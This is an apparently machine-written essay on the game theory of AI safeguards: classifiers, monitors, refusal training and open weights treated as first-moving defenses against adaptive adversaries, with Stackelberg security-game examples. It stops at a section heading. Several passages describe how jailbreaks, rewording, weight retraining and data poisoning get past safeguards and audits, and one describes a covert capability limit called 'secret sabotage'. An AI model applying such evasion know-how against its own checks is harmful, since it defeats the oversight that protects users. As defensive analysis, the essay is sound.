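# First-mover disadvantage in AI safeguards: fixed defenses against adversaries who adapt

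## What it means for a safeguard to move first

An AI safeguard is a measure against a particular harm that involves an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon, or a subtle change to a photograph that spoils it as training material for facial recognition. The defender, who may be a company or a person protecting their own pictures, sets the safeguard, and the adversary tries to get past it. The defender usually has to choose first, so the adversary can study or test the safeguard before deciding what to do. The first-mover disadvantage is the extra loss the defender suffers as a result.

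Take someone who wants to post pictures online but stay out of facial recognition databases. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey shift the pixels of a picture slightly, so that a recognition system trained on it should learn the wrong features and fail on later, unaltered photographs of the same face. Once a company has copied the picture from the web, the owner cannot change that copy. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that the alteration then has to fool every recognition system anyone builds afterwards, including systems built specifically to resist it. The company can simply wait for better technology, because faces change slowly: a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. And since the company's model is private, the owner never finds out whether the alteration worked. (Radiya-Dixit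 and colleagues follow the convention of their field and call the photo's owner the attacker, although the owner is the one with something to protect.)

Like the photo's owner, a company that filters requests to its own chatbot commits to a defense before its adversaries act. The company is in a better position because it can change its defense afterward, and the owner can't. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters against requests for help with hacking, and researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got around them. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

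The order of moves doesn't depend on who is in the right. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a person who fools a finished recognition system, for example by changing their appearance, has the advantage because the system's owner has already committed. Adversaries sometimes have to move first too. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious worker who slips corrupted examples into an AI company's training data, which auditors can inspect afterwards. But if the worker has learned which examples the auditors tend to recheck, the auditors moved first by adopting that policy, and the worker is responding to it.

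### How long each kind of safeguard stays fixed

A classifier is an automated system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or blocked. AI companies typically build one from a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still producing it, estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Both learn from examples that another AI model generates from a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

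The boundary such a classifier has learned, including its blind spots, stays fixed between training runs. To change it, the company edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. Anthropic replaced its hacking filter within three weeks, but the biology filter took longer. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting rules, followed by retraining, before the company announced a narrower filter on August 7. Some newer filters don't need retraining to change their rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models interpret written rules when they are used, so an operator can change the rules immediately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety*.

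The adversary can see some of how a classifier behaves, but much less than the defender can. When the filter blocks Fable 5 users, they get a notice and a weaker model answers instead, so an adversary learns whether each attempt was blocked. Sharma and colleagues published their full lists of rules but left out other details to keep the system secure.

A defender who expects this kind of probing can block more than the clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak, a technique that gets past an AI system's safeguards, may then reach only that band and not the dangerous material beyond it. Defenders most fear a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain (each study sets its own threshold for "most"). The margin also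 affects honest users, whose harmless requests can be blocked. When Anthropic redrew the biology filter in August, the number of biology-related requests it diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests, which gives some idea of how wide the first margin was.

Monitors review records of use after the event. They can detect patterns that no single request would reveal, and the company can then close the account. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 lists this offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers. The adversary can't see the monitoring until the company acts. Monitoring sometimes lets the defender move second. A company that keeps its records can run a detection method invented in June on conversations from March, which the adversary can no longer reword. By then, the adversary may already have what they wanted. *International AI Safety Report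 2026* also warns that some forms of misuse are hard to detect.

Refusal training puts the safeguard inside the main model, which learns to decline harmful requests. To strengthen it, developers collect or construct attacks that work and train the model to refuse those too. This method depends on having specific examples of failure, which is why *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse. What the model has learned mostly stays fixed until the next round of training, though there are exceptions. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The adversary sees only the refusal, but can then reword the request and try again.

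A protective change to an image becomes permanent once the image is posted. The adversary sees the picture and usually has the tool that made the change, because these tools are public. A facial recognition company can run them on its own pictures and compare the originals with the altered versions.

The last kind of safeguard is built into a published model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs, and some companies release them for anyone to download. Companies that host their own models combine several safeguards, a practice known as defense in depth, but most of these do not come with a downloaded model. Only the safeguards trained into the weights do, and the company cannot update them in copies already downloaded. An adversary can inspect and change all of the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that once the company's open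 models are released, determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report that a small amount of further training can also undo techniques designed to make models resist such changes.

### The terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Suppose a city has two tram lines and one ticket inspector. The tram company publishes its inspection plan, and a passenger who would rather not pay reads it before picking a line, since either one will get them home. The company is the leader, the player who commits first, and the passenger is the follower, who chooses after seeing that commitment.

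If a transit company sends its only inspector to the north line every day, it is playing a pure strategy, meaning one definite action. A passenger's best response, the action that benefits them most given what the company does, is to ride the south line without a ticket. If the company instead rolls a die each morning and sends the inspector north on a one, two or three and south otherwise, it is playing a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over actions. The realized draw is the action the die selects that morning, such as south after a five. A passenger who knows how the company uses the die still doesn't know where the inspector is. But if a friend texts that the inspector is on the south line, the die no longer protects the company, because the passenger can ride north without a ticket.

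A game is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. The fare is zero-sum because every dollar the passenger keeps is a dollar the company does not get. Safeguards are rarely zero-sum. For example, a filter that blocks a nurse's question about a drug hurts the defender without helping the adversary.

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources commits to the probability of guarding each target, and an adversary then chooses which target to attack. Kim and colleagues propose using these games to decide where scarce reviewers should look for failures in AI systems, with fields such as coding, medicine and law as the targets. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the same idea to a single conversation. Each answer from the chatbot is a commitment, and the person trying to jailbreak it reads that answer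 before writing the next prompt.

The name comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. In one standard example, the leader makes 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while the follower makes 1,000 and earns 1 million. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have earned about 1.78 million. Moving first is therefore not a disadvantage in itself. The leader benefits because the rival's best response to a large output is to cut its own, whereas the passenger's best response to an inspector on the north line is to take the south line, which hurts the company. Anyone who says that safeguards suffer from moving first has to explain when the adversary's best response will hurt the defender in the same way.

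### What the adversary knows

The follower's advantage also depends on how much the follower has learned about the first move. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish static attacks, which are written without regard to the defense, from adaptive attacks, which the adversary revises in response to it. A list of jailbreaks that worked on last year's models is static. A developer who tests a new filter only against such a list has made the adversary move first, which is easier for the defender. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the adversary gets the forbidden result) on that test is therefore weak evidence that the filter will stop adaptive attacks.

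Nasr and colleagues also sort adversaries by access. Some know everything about the model, including its weights and internal states. Others can only send it inputs and see the numerical scores it gives possible outputs. The rest can send inputs but see only the final answer. Anyone who downloads a published model has the most access, while the user of a hosted chatbot normally has the least.

Cryptographers have long preferred to assume the worst about what an attacker knows. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption about AI defenses, and Kim and colleagues call a version of it a "conservative design principle". They reason that real adversaries learn only parts of an auditing policy, but a policy that works even after it leaks will probably also work in milder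 conditions.

### Randomize, hide or update

Researchers and companies have proposed three ways for a defender to offset the disadvantage of moving first. One is to randomize, as the tram company does with its die, so that an adversary who knows the policy still does not know today's draw. Kim and colleagues want auditors of training data to do this, because an adversary can exploit even slight regularities in who gets rechecked.

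Another option is to hide the safeguard so that the adversary has less to respond to, but this also hides it from honest users. Anthropic tried a strong form of this with Fable 5, covertly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage," and it had backed down by the day after launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

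The defender can also update the safeguard so that what the adversary has learned goes out of date. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, on the stricter safeguards the company applies to its more dangerous models, sets out a plan to make jailbreaks harder, detect the ones that still happen, and keep improving the defenses. This only works if the defender notices the bypass and still controls what needs changing, which is not the case for the photo's owner or the publisher of a downloaded model.

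Evidence on these remedies comes from several very different sources, each with its own limits. A theorem in game theory holds wherever its assumptions do, but someone still has to check what real adversaries want and what they can see. Laboratory attacks can show that a defense breaks, but when they fail, a better attack may still exist. Laboratory teams also often have more access and computing power than a criminal would. Field trials of patrols and inspections record how real offenders react to unpredictability, but a driver deciding whether to speed cannot try thousands of variations overnight, as someone attacking an AI model may be able to. When companies pay people to attack a commercial AI product, the results show roughly how much time and money a bypass takes, at least for people working under the contest's rules. Incidents in deployed systems involve real adversaries, but a bypass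 that nobody notices is never recorded. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models change so quickly that safeguards are difficult to test under realistic conditions, and according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers vary widely in how much they share about the safeguards they run.

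## Theory: when committing first hurts, and what randomization repairs

In a simple zero-sum game, an adversary can attack through either of two channels, A and B, and the defender can check only one at a time. The defender loses 4 from an unchecked attack on A and 2 from an unchecked attack on B. If the defender checks the channel under attack, the attack fails and the defender loses nothing.

Suppose the defender picks one channel permanently and the adversary can see which. If the defender checks B, the adversary attacks A and the defender loses 4. If the defender checks A, the adversary attacks B and the defender loses 2. So the defender's best visible pure choice is to check A, which loses 2.

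Now suppose the defender picks a channel to check at random before each attack, choosing A with probability p. The adversary knows p but not which channel was picked. On average, the defender then loses 4(1 − p) from an attack on A and 2p from an attack on B. The adversary chooses the attack with the larger average loss, so the defender minimizes that loss by making the two equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where the defender loses 4/3 on average from either attack.

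The defender would also lose 4/3 if both sides chose at the same time. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, a leader who commits to the best mixed strategy does as well as in simultaneous play. The first-mover disadvantage in the example is therefore the difference between losing 2 and losing 4/3, and only a defender who commits to a definite action suffers it. Randomizing removes that difference, but moving second would be better still, because a defender who could see which channel the attack was coming through could check that channel and lose nothing.

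### If the draw leaks

Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains that the adversary is usually assumed to know the odds because it can watch the defender many times and learn how often each action comes up. The defender's loss rises only if the adversary also sees today's draw before attacking. Two thirds of the time the defender is checking A, so the adversary attacks B and the defender loses 2. The other third of the time the adversary attacks A and the defender loses 4. The average loss is then 8/3, which is twice what it would be if the draw stayed secret and more than the 2 that the defender would lose by always checking A.

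A defender whose draws always leak should therefore stop randomizing. If the draws leak with probability q, the mixture's average loss is 4/3 + (4/3)q, which is less than 2 when q is below one half.

An adversary might also see only part of the draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) works through a case with two guards and four targets, in which the adversary can always see whether target 1 has a guard. Without this leak, the defender's best plan has an expected payoff of 0. With it, the payoff depends on which targets are guarded together. If the guards always go either to targets 1 and 2 or to targets 3 and 4, a look at target 1 reveals where both guards are, and the payoff falls to −4/3. Mixing up the pairs, while guarding each target as often as before, raises it to −8/9. The best plan with the leak keeps one guard on target 1 permanently, so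 that looking there reveals nothing, and randomizes only the other guard's position, which raises the payoff to −1/3.

Finding the best plan gets difficult for larger problems. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in the usual method of solving these games becomes NP-hard once any target can leak, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the number of targets grows. The step is manageable if only a few targets can leak.

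### If the adversary can try again

So far the adversary has had one attempt. Against the 2/3 mixture, an adversary who always tries A succeeds 1/3 of the time. If the same adversary gets ten tries, with no penalty for failing and a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or 98%. If the defender excludes the adversary after the first catch, the chance of ever succeeding is still 1/3, because an adversary who fails on the first try doesn't get another.

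Even one free retry is enough to cancel the benefit of randomizing here. Suppose the adversary wants a single success and has two tries. They try A, and if that fails they try B. With a fresh draw each time, the defender's expected loss is

$$4(1-p) + 2p^2 = 2 + 2(1-p)^2,$$

which is at least 2 for every value of p. The defender can do no better than always checking A. This depends partly on the numbers. If both channels were worth 4, a fair coin would still reduce the loss from 4 to 3 against an adversary with two tries, though against ten tries the loss would be 3.996.

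Keeping the same draw between tries doesn't solve the problem either. An adversary who tries A and fails learns that the defender is checking A, and goes through B next. With the 2/3 mixture, the expected loss is again 8/3, the same as if the draw had leaked. A company is in roughly this position if its classifier's blind spots stay the same until the next training run and its users can reword a blocked request without penalty.

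Exclusion makes randomizing worthwhile again, but it also changes how often the defender should check each target. If an adversary keeps attacking until caught, always checking A would let them attack B forever. Checking A 2/3 of the time does better, but this adversary now prefers B, where they get two attacks through on average before the first catch, for a total loss of 4. Checking A only about 59% of the time reduces the loss to about 2.8. These results depend on exclusion working, because an adversary who can return under another name can keep retrying without penalty.

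### Games in which committing first helps

In a zero-sum game, committing first is at best harmless to the leader, but in other games, such as Stackelberg's market, it can be an advantage. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a two-by-two example in 2006, and Korzhyk and colleagues use the same game with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs. The original numbers happen to fit a company that reviews apps built by an outside developer. A thorough review gives the company a payoff 1 lower than a light one, and the company gains 2 if the developer complies with its rules. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

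| | Developer cuts corners | Developer complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Light review** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Thorough review** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the company reviews lightly, since that gets it 1 more whatever the developer does. The developer can predict this, so it cuts corners, and the company gets 2. If the company can commit to thorough reviews, the developer does better by complying, and the company gets 3. The company can do better still by committing to review thoroughly half the time. The developer then averages 1/2 whether it complies or cuts corners, and if it complies, the company averages 3.5.

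The commitment has to be binding, because once the developer has complied, the company would prefer to skip the thorough reviews. If the developer expects that, the company is back to 2.

Game theorists compare such payoffs with those of a Nash equilibrium, the usual prediction when both sides move at once, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) defines separate measures for the benefit of committing to a pure strategy, the benefit of committing to a mixed one, and the ratio between the two kinds of commitment. In the review game, committing to a pure strategy adds 1 to the company's payoff, and committing to a mixed one adds another half.

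*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the general result for two-player games in which each side has a finite number of actions, the leader can commit to any mixed strategy, and the follower learns the probabilities and always chooses a best response. In these games, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash payoffs. The comparison is between sets because an indifferent follower may leave the leader with any of several payoffs. As Korzhyk and colleagues explain, the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy, so having more options can't hurt it, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor.

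A first mover can still be at a disadvantage in the many cases where the theorem's conditions don't hold. The defender who always checks A loses 2 instead of 4/3 because a pure commitment isn't necessarily the best mixed one. The theorem also assumes that the follower doesn't see the realized draw. If the adversary gets several tries, the game has to include them. A company that runs one fixed classifier on all traffic has committed to something close to a pure strategy, so it can't count on the theorem's guarantee.

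### The security game model

Stackelberg security games extend the two-channel example to many targets and to payoffs that aren't zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues use the version in Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues' *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (2009), which addresses the concern that attackers could exploit predictable placements of police officers, dog teams and checkpoints. Airport police and air marshals in the United States have used schedules based on such models.

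In the simplest case the defender has K resources, each of which can cover one target. The defender commits to a coverage probability c<sub>i</sub> for each target i, and these probabilities can add up to at most K. Each target has four payoffs: what the defender gets if the adversary attacks it while it is covered or uncovered, and what the adversary gets in the same two cases. The model assumes that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the adversary. If the adversary attacks target i, the expected payoffs to the defender (d) and the adversary (a) are

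$$U_d(i) = c_i\,U_d^{cov}(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_d^{unc}(i)$$

$$U_a(i) = c_i\,U_a^{cov}(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_a^{unc}(i)$$

The adversary attacks the target where U<sub>a</sub> is highest, and the defender chooses coverage to maximize U<sub>d</sub> at that target. One way to solve this is to find, for each target, the best coverage that would lead the adversary to attack it, and then keep the best of these results. In a zero-sum game, the defender only needs to maximize the lowest U<sub>d</sub> across targets. For the two channels, that gives 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, as before.

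The defender needs to know the adversary's payoffs to do this calculation, whereas the adversary only needs to know the coverage. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that real defenders generally don't know those payoffs exactly, and the answer can depend on them a lot. Suppose the adversary gains 1 from an unchecked attack on either channel, while the defender still loses 4 on A and 2 on B. The adversary then attacks whichever channel has less coverage. The defender would rather have the attack on B, so it should cover A slightly more than half the time. Its expected loss is 1.02 if it covers A 51% of the time and 1.002 at 50.1%. At exactly 50%, the adversary is indifferent, and the defender's expected loss is 1 if the adversary picks B and 2 if it picks A.

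The standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so here the adversary picks B and the defender loses 1. This assumption favors the defender, but without it the problem has no exact solution, because the defender could always gain a little more by moving closer to 50%. Korzhyk and colleagues treat it as a technical convenience because the defender can usually shift the coverage slightly to make the adversary strictly prefer the target the defender wants.

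Korzhyk and colleagues mainly asked what a defender should do without knowing whether the adversary is watching. In a large class of security games, the defender can use the same strategy either way. If a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, every optimal strategy for a defender who moves first is also a Nash strategy for simultaneous play. In the modified channel game, for example, the defender should split its checks evenly in both cases. This result can fail when the adversary can attack several targets at once. In simulated games with such adversaries, the first mover's strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in a relatively large share of cases. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI safeguards, since someone with a chatbot account can attack in many places at once.

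### Why mixed commitments are fragile

Recent work casts further doubt on the tie-breaking assumption. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. The even split in the modified channel game is unstable because the adversary can switch from B to A without lowering its own payoff and double the defender's loss. The company's policy of reviewing half the apps thoroughly is also unstable. If the developer breaks the tie by cutting corners, the company gets 1.5, less than it would get with no commitment.

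Bulinski and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. In their main theorem, the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure or else mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, the pure commitments are stable.

The proof starts by dividing the leader's possible mixed strategies into regions according to how the follower would respond. Within a region the leader's payoff is a linear function of the probabilities, so the best strategy is at a corner. If that corner isn't a pure strategy, it lies on a border between regions, where the follower is indifferent between two responses. The two responses would be equally good for the leader only by coincidence. Bulinski and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two game whose follower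 has the same payoffs as the developer above. With those payoffs, the tie is harmless to the leader only if the leader's payoffs in the two columns have the same total. In the review game the totals are 3 and 7, so the leader's payoff depends on which response the follower picks.

The damage is also unlikely to be tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and a tie broken against the leader would lower the leader's payoff by at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends on how many actions each side has.

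This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, though few real safeguards are zero-sum. In these games, whenever the adversary is indifferent between two attacks, the defender is too. With the original 2/3 mixture, for example, the defender loses 4/3 however the adversary breaks the tie.

Randomizing is still reasonable, since von Stengel and Zamir had already shown that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff by moving slightly off the tie. Deciding how far to move is hard in practice. With 51% coverage on A, the defender in the modified game loses 1.02 if the adversary chooses correctly. But an adversary who attacks A anyway, out of carelessness or spite, lowers their chance of success by only two percentage points, and the defender loses 1.96. At 60% coverage, the defender loses slightly more in the normal case, 1.2, but the same mistake lowers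 the adversary's chance of success by twenty points, and the defender loses 1.6. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that choose the distance systematically by assuming that the follower may pick any nearly optimal response, including the one worst for the leader, though they say these methods don't scale.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to security games, because it concerns payoff tables in which every entry can vary independently. In a security game with three or more targets, many entries must be equal, because the payoff depends only on which target the adversary attacks and whether it is covered. Such games are a vanishingly small part of all possible games, so a statement about "almost all" games could in principle hold for none of them. The modified channel game shows that the fragility does occur in security games, but not how often.

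### Applying the model to AI

Kim and colleagues propose using security games for AI oversight at three stages: checking training data, testing a model before release, and deciding which model should handle which task. At the first stage, the targets are human judgments about which of two answers is better, and the scarce resource is the auditors' time. They cite earlier research in which corrupting 1–5% of such data meaningfully shifted a model's outputs.

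Repeated attempts can favor the defender when an adversary needs that many corrupted examples rather than a single jailbreak. Suppose a worker corrupts 100 of 10,000 judgments and the auditors recheck 200, chosen at random. The chance that they recheck at least one corrupted judgment is about 87%. But if the auditors always recheck the same group of workers, and the adversary knows this and isn't in that group, the chance is zero. Even when auditors do recheck a corrupted judgment, they may not recognize it, since Kim and colleagues point out that poisoning can work with data that looks harmless.

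For testing before release, the four payoffs would reflect how much damage a failure does in each field. Coding errors may be frequent but fairly minor, while medical errors may be rarer and much more harmful. In the third proposal, the defender assigns stronger and weaker models to tasks, and an "attack" is either a malicious prompt or an ordinary failure on a task given to a weaker model. Treating ordinary failures as an adversary is a worst-case assumption. When reviewers are busy with medicine, a model's mistakes don't shift to law, so a schedule designed to prevent that shift may put reviewers in the wrong places.

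Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, and their paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas. They acknowledge that the payoffs for auditing depend on how much harm each corrupted example causes, which would have to be estimated from noisy data and with workers who may be colluding. They also note that in deployment the list of tasks is open-ended and the payoffs can change quickly. The paper ends with a call for researchers to build empirical testbeds.

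How well the model fits also depends on which resource is scarce. Human reviewers fit it well, because a reviewer who is reading medical answers can't read legal ones at the same time. An automated classifier can read every request, and is limited mainly by how many harmless requests the company is willing to block. The basic security game doesn't include a payoff for blocking harmless requests.

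*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu's model of a jailbreak conversation, also includes no penalty for refusing legitimate requests. The defender's payoff is −1 if the conversation ends in a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the best possible score. The chatbot chooses whether to accept, refuse or redirect in each round without randomizing.

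Unlike Kim and colleagues, Han and Zhu tested a defense. Their system simulates how an adversary might continue the conversation, stores prompts that led to jailbreaks in the simulation or in reality, and blocks new prompts that are close in meaning to the stored ones. The adversary was an automated search that could send prompts to the model and receive its answers, but had no access to its internals. Han and Zhu ran two versions of the search five times each, with and without the defense. Against DeepSeek-V3, with 200 rounds per run, the stronger version found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks without the defense and 39.4 with it. With 100 rounds, the average fell from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3, from 36.0 to 23.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus. On Llama 3.1 70B it fell only from 33.8 to 27.2, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

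Halving the number of jailbreaks helps against an adversary who needs many of them. But 39 successes in 200 rounds is about one in five, so an adversary who needs only one would probably not have to wait long. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defense spares ordinary users, but they report no test on ordinary requests. They also report no test against a search redesigned to get around the blocking rule, which an adversary who had studied the defense would try.

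## Theory: when hiding a safeguard is worth more than announcing it

In the two-channel game, a defender who announces a 2/3 chance of checking A loses 4/3 on average. Announcing nothing makes no difference against an adversary who has never seen a check but reasons carefully, since the defender also loses 4/3 on average when both sides choose at the same time.

Secrecy helps against an adversary who flips a coin to choose between A and B. A defender who always checks A loses nothing half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. But once the adversary notices the pattern, every attack comes through B and the loss rises to 2. The mixture loses 4/3 against both kinds of adversary, so the secret pattern beats it only if the adversary fails to notice the pattern for more than two thirds of the attacks. The defender may not know when the adversary has noticed.

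Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study how quickly this kind of advantage shrinks as the adversary observes more. Their adversary sees a limited number of past draws and treats the observed frequencies as the defender's true odds. In one of their zero-sum examples, the defender plays the first of two actions with probability p, and gets p, 1 − p or 3 − 4p depending on which of three responses the adversary picks. The best p to announce is 1/2, which gets the defender 1/2. The third response would then be a mistake, because it gives the defender 1. But an adversary who has seen a single draw, and it was the first action, will guess that p is 1 and pick that response. If the draw was the second action, the defender still gets 1/2, so the average is 3/4. This bonus of 1/4 shrinks to about 0.09 if the adversary has seen ten draws, and to about 0.0002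 after a hundred.

In most games that aren't zero-sum, limited observation can hurt the leader instead. The leader's ideal strategy leaves the follower indifferent between responses, so a small error in the follower's estimate of that strategy can lead it to choose a response that is worse for the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai recommend changing the strategy slightly so that the follower prefers the response the leader wants. The leader's payoff then approaches the ideal one as the follower sees more draws from the strategy, so the leader benefits from being watched for longer.

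### When it doesn't matter who is watching

A defender often doesn't know whether the adversary is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best announced coverage is also a Nash strategy for an unobserved defender, provided the defender can drop any target from the group that one resource covers. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers one place. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly out and back. A marshal could pose as a civilian on one leg, but this would meet the condition only if the adversary believed that the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

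The proof first considers a defender whose strategy the adversary can't observe. Because extra coverage always helps the defender and hurts the adversary, Korzhyk and colleagues can convert the game into a zero-sum one in which the defender has the same Nash strategies. Those strategies minimize the adversary's payoff from its best attack.

The best announced coverage also minimizes the adversary's best payoff. Suppose it didn't. The defender could then switch to coverage that does, and remove just enough from the adversary's original favorite targets to keep them the most attractive. The adversary would still attack one of those targets, but they would have more coverage than under the original plan, so the defender would do better. The original plan therefore can't have been the best. This argument requires the freedom to drop targets, because the defender has to reduce coverage on some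 targets without changing it on others.

Without that freedom, the two strategies can differ greatly. In one example, a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the adversary never wants to attack 3 or 4. The defender gets 10 from an attack on target 1 if it is guarded and 9 if it isn't, but −2 from an attack on target 2 if it is guarded and −3 if it isn't. If the adversary is watching, the defender guards the first pair only half the time. This makes target 1 just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender gets 9.5 on average. If the adversary isn't watching, the defender gains nothing by guarding 3 and 4, so the guard always covers the first pair. The adversary predicts this and attacks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

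Such cases were uncommon in simulations with one attack, where the announced strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of random games. Several simultaneous attacks make the problem worse, even if the defender can cover any single target. Suppose there are three targets, one guard and two attacks. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For each of the other targets, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Guarding target 1 is therefore useful almost entirely as a deterrent. A defender whom the adversary can observe guards it two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and loses 5 on average. A hidden defender can't deter attacks this way and has little reason to guard target 1. The adversary knows this and attacks it, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

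Korzhyk and colleagues also suggest a model in which the adversary observes the defender's odds with some probability. If the best announced strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the probability.

### Secrets the adversary can't work out

In the models so far, both sides know the payoffs and the number of guards, so an adversary who can't see the coverage can still deduce it. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) lets the defender hide the number of guards.

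In their example, a police station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest. The police lose 12 from a successful attack in district A or B and 2 from one in district C. With one unit, they split its time between A and B and lose 6. With two units that the adversary knows about, they cover A and B 7/8 of the time each and C 1/4 of the time, and lose 1.5. If they always put the second unit in plain clothes, the adversary sees one unit every day and can't tell whether there is a second. Attacking A or B is still worth 3 on average, compared with at most 2 for C, so the police can leave C empty and fully cover A and B on two-unit days. Their loss on those days falls to zero, while their loss on one-unit days stays at 6.

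If catching someone in C is worth 8 to the police, announcing becomes better. With two units and the same announced coverage, the adversary is indifferent between districts and, under the usual tie-breaking assumption, attacks C. The police then gain 0.5, compared with 0 if they hide the second unit.

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, hiding resources is never worse for the defender than announcing them. In randomly generated games that mixed zero-sum payoffs with unrelated ones, secrecy had the higher average payoff only when the zero-sum part had a weight above about 0.93. They regard most security problems as close to zero-sum and suggest this helps explain why police use plainclothes officers. The findings support secrecy less strongly for AI safeguards, where blocking honest users accounts for a large part of the defender's losses.

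Guo and colleagues extend a 2011 model by Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier, in which the defender hides its real level of protection and sends a possibly deceptive signal about its strength. The extended model lets the defender understate its resources but not overstate them, and lets it randomize between signals. One argument for secrecy in this literature is that heavy protection can reveal which targets are valuable. But Zhuang and Bier's review of secrecy and deception in homeland security also found many examples in which disclosure works better.

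The value of hiding also depends on how many routes the adversary has. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares intruders who know where a network's sensors are, have partial beliefs about where they are, or know nothing about them. In the network of the MiR100, an industrial robot, a few components lay on most of the routes, and the defender's best placement and results were the same in all three cases. In Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable test network with four largely independent lines of attack, the best placement and the results both changed with what the intruder knew. Kouam and Rass considered only fixed placements, though, because they think randomized ones are hard to carry out. A defender who openly randomized placements might therefore get some of the benefit they attribute to secrecy.

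Adversaries can also hide what they value. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and adjusts the patrols to how much a poacher seems to value each area. A poacher who especially values area 1 can behave like one who doesn't. The ranger then patrols that area 1/2 of the time instead of 3/4, which raises the poacher's average payoff from 0 to 1. Gan and colleagues propose shifting the patrols slightly so that the less interested type of poacher would attack area 2. A poacher who wants area 1 would then have to attack area 2 to imitate that type, which isn't worth it. The adjustment lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005 when the poacher is the less interested type.

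### Announcing in order to deter

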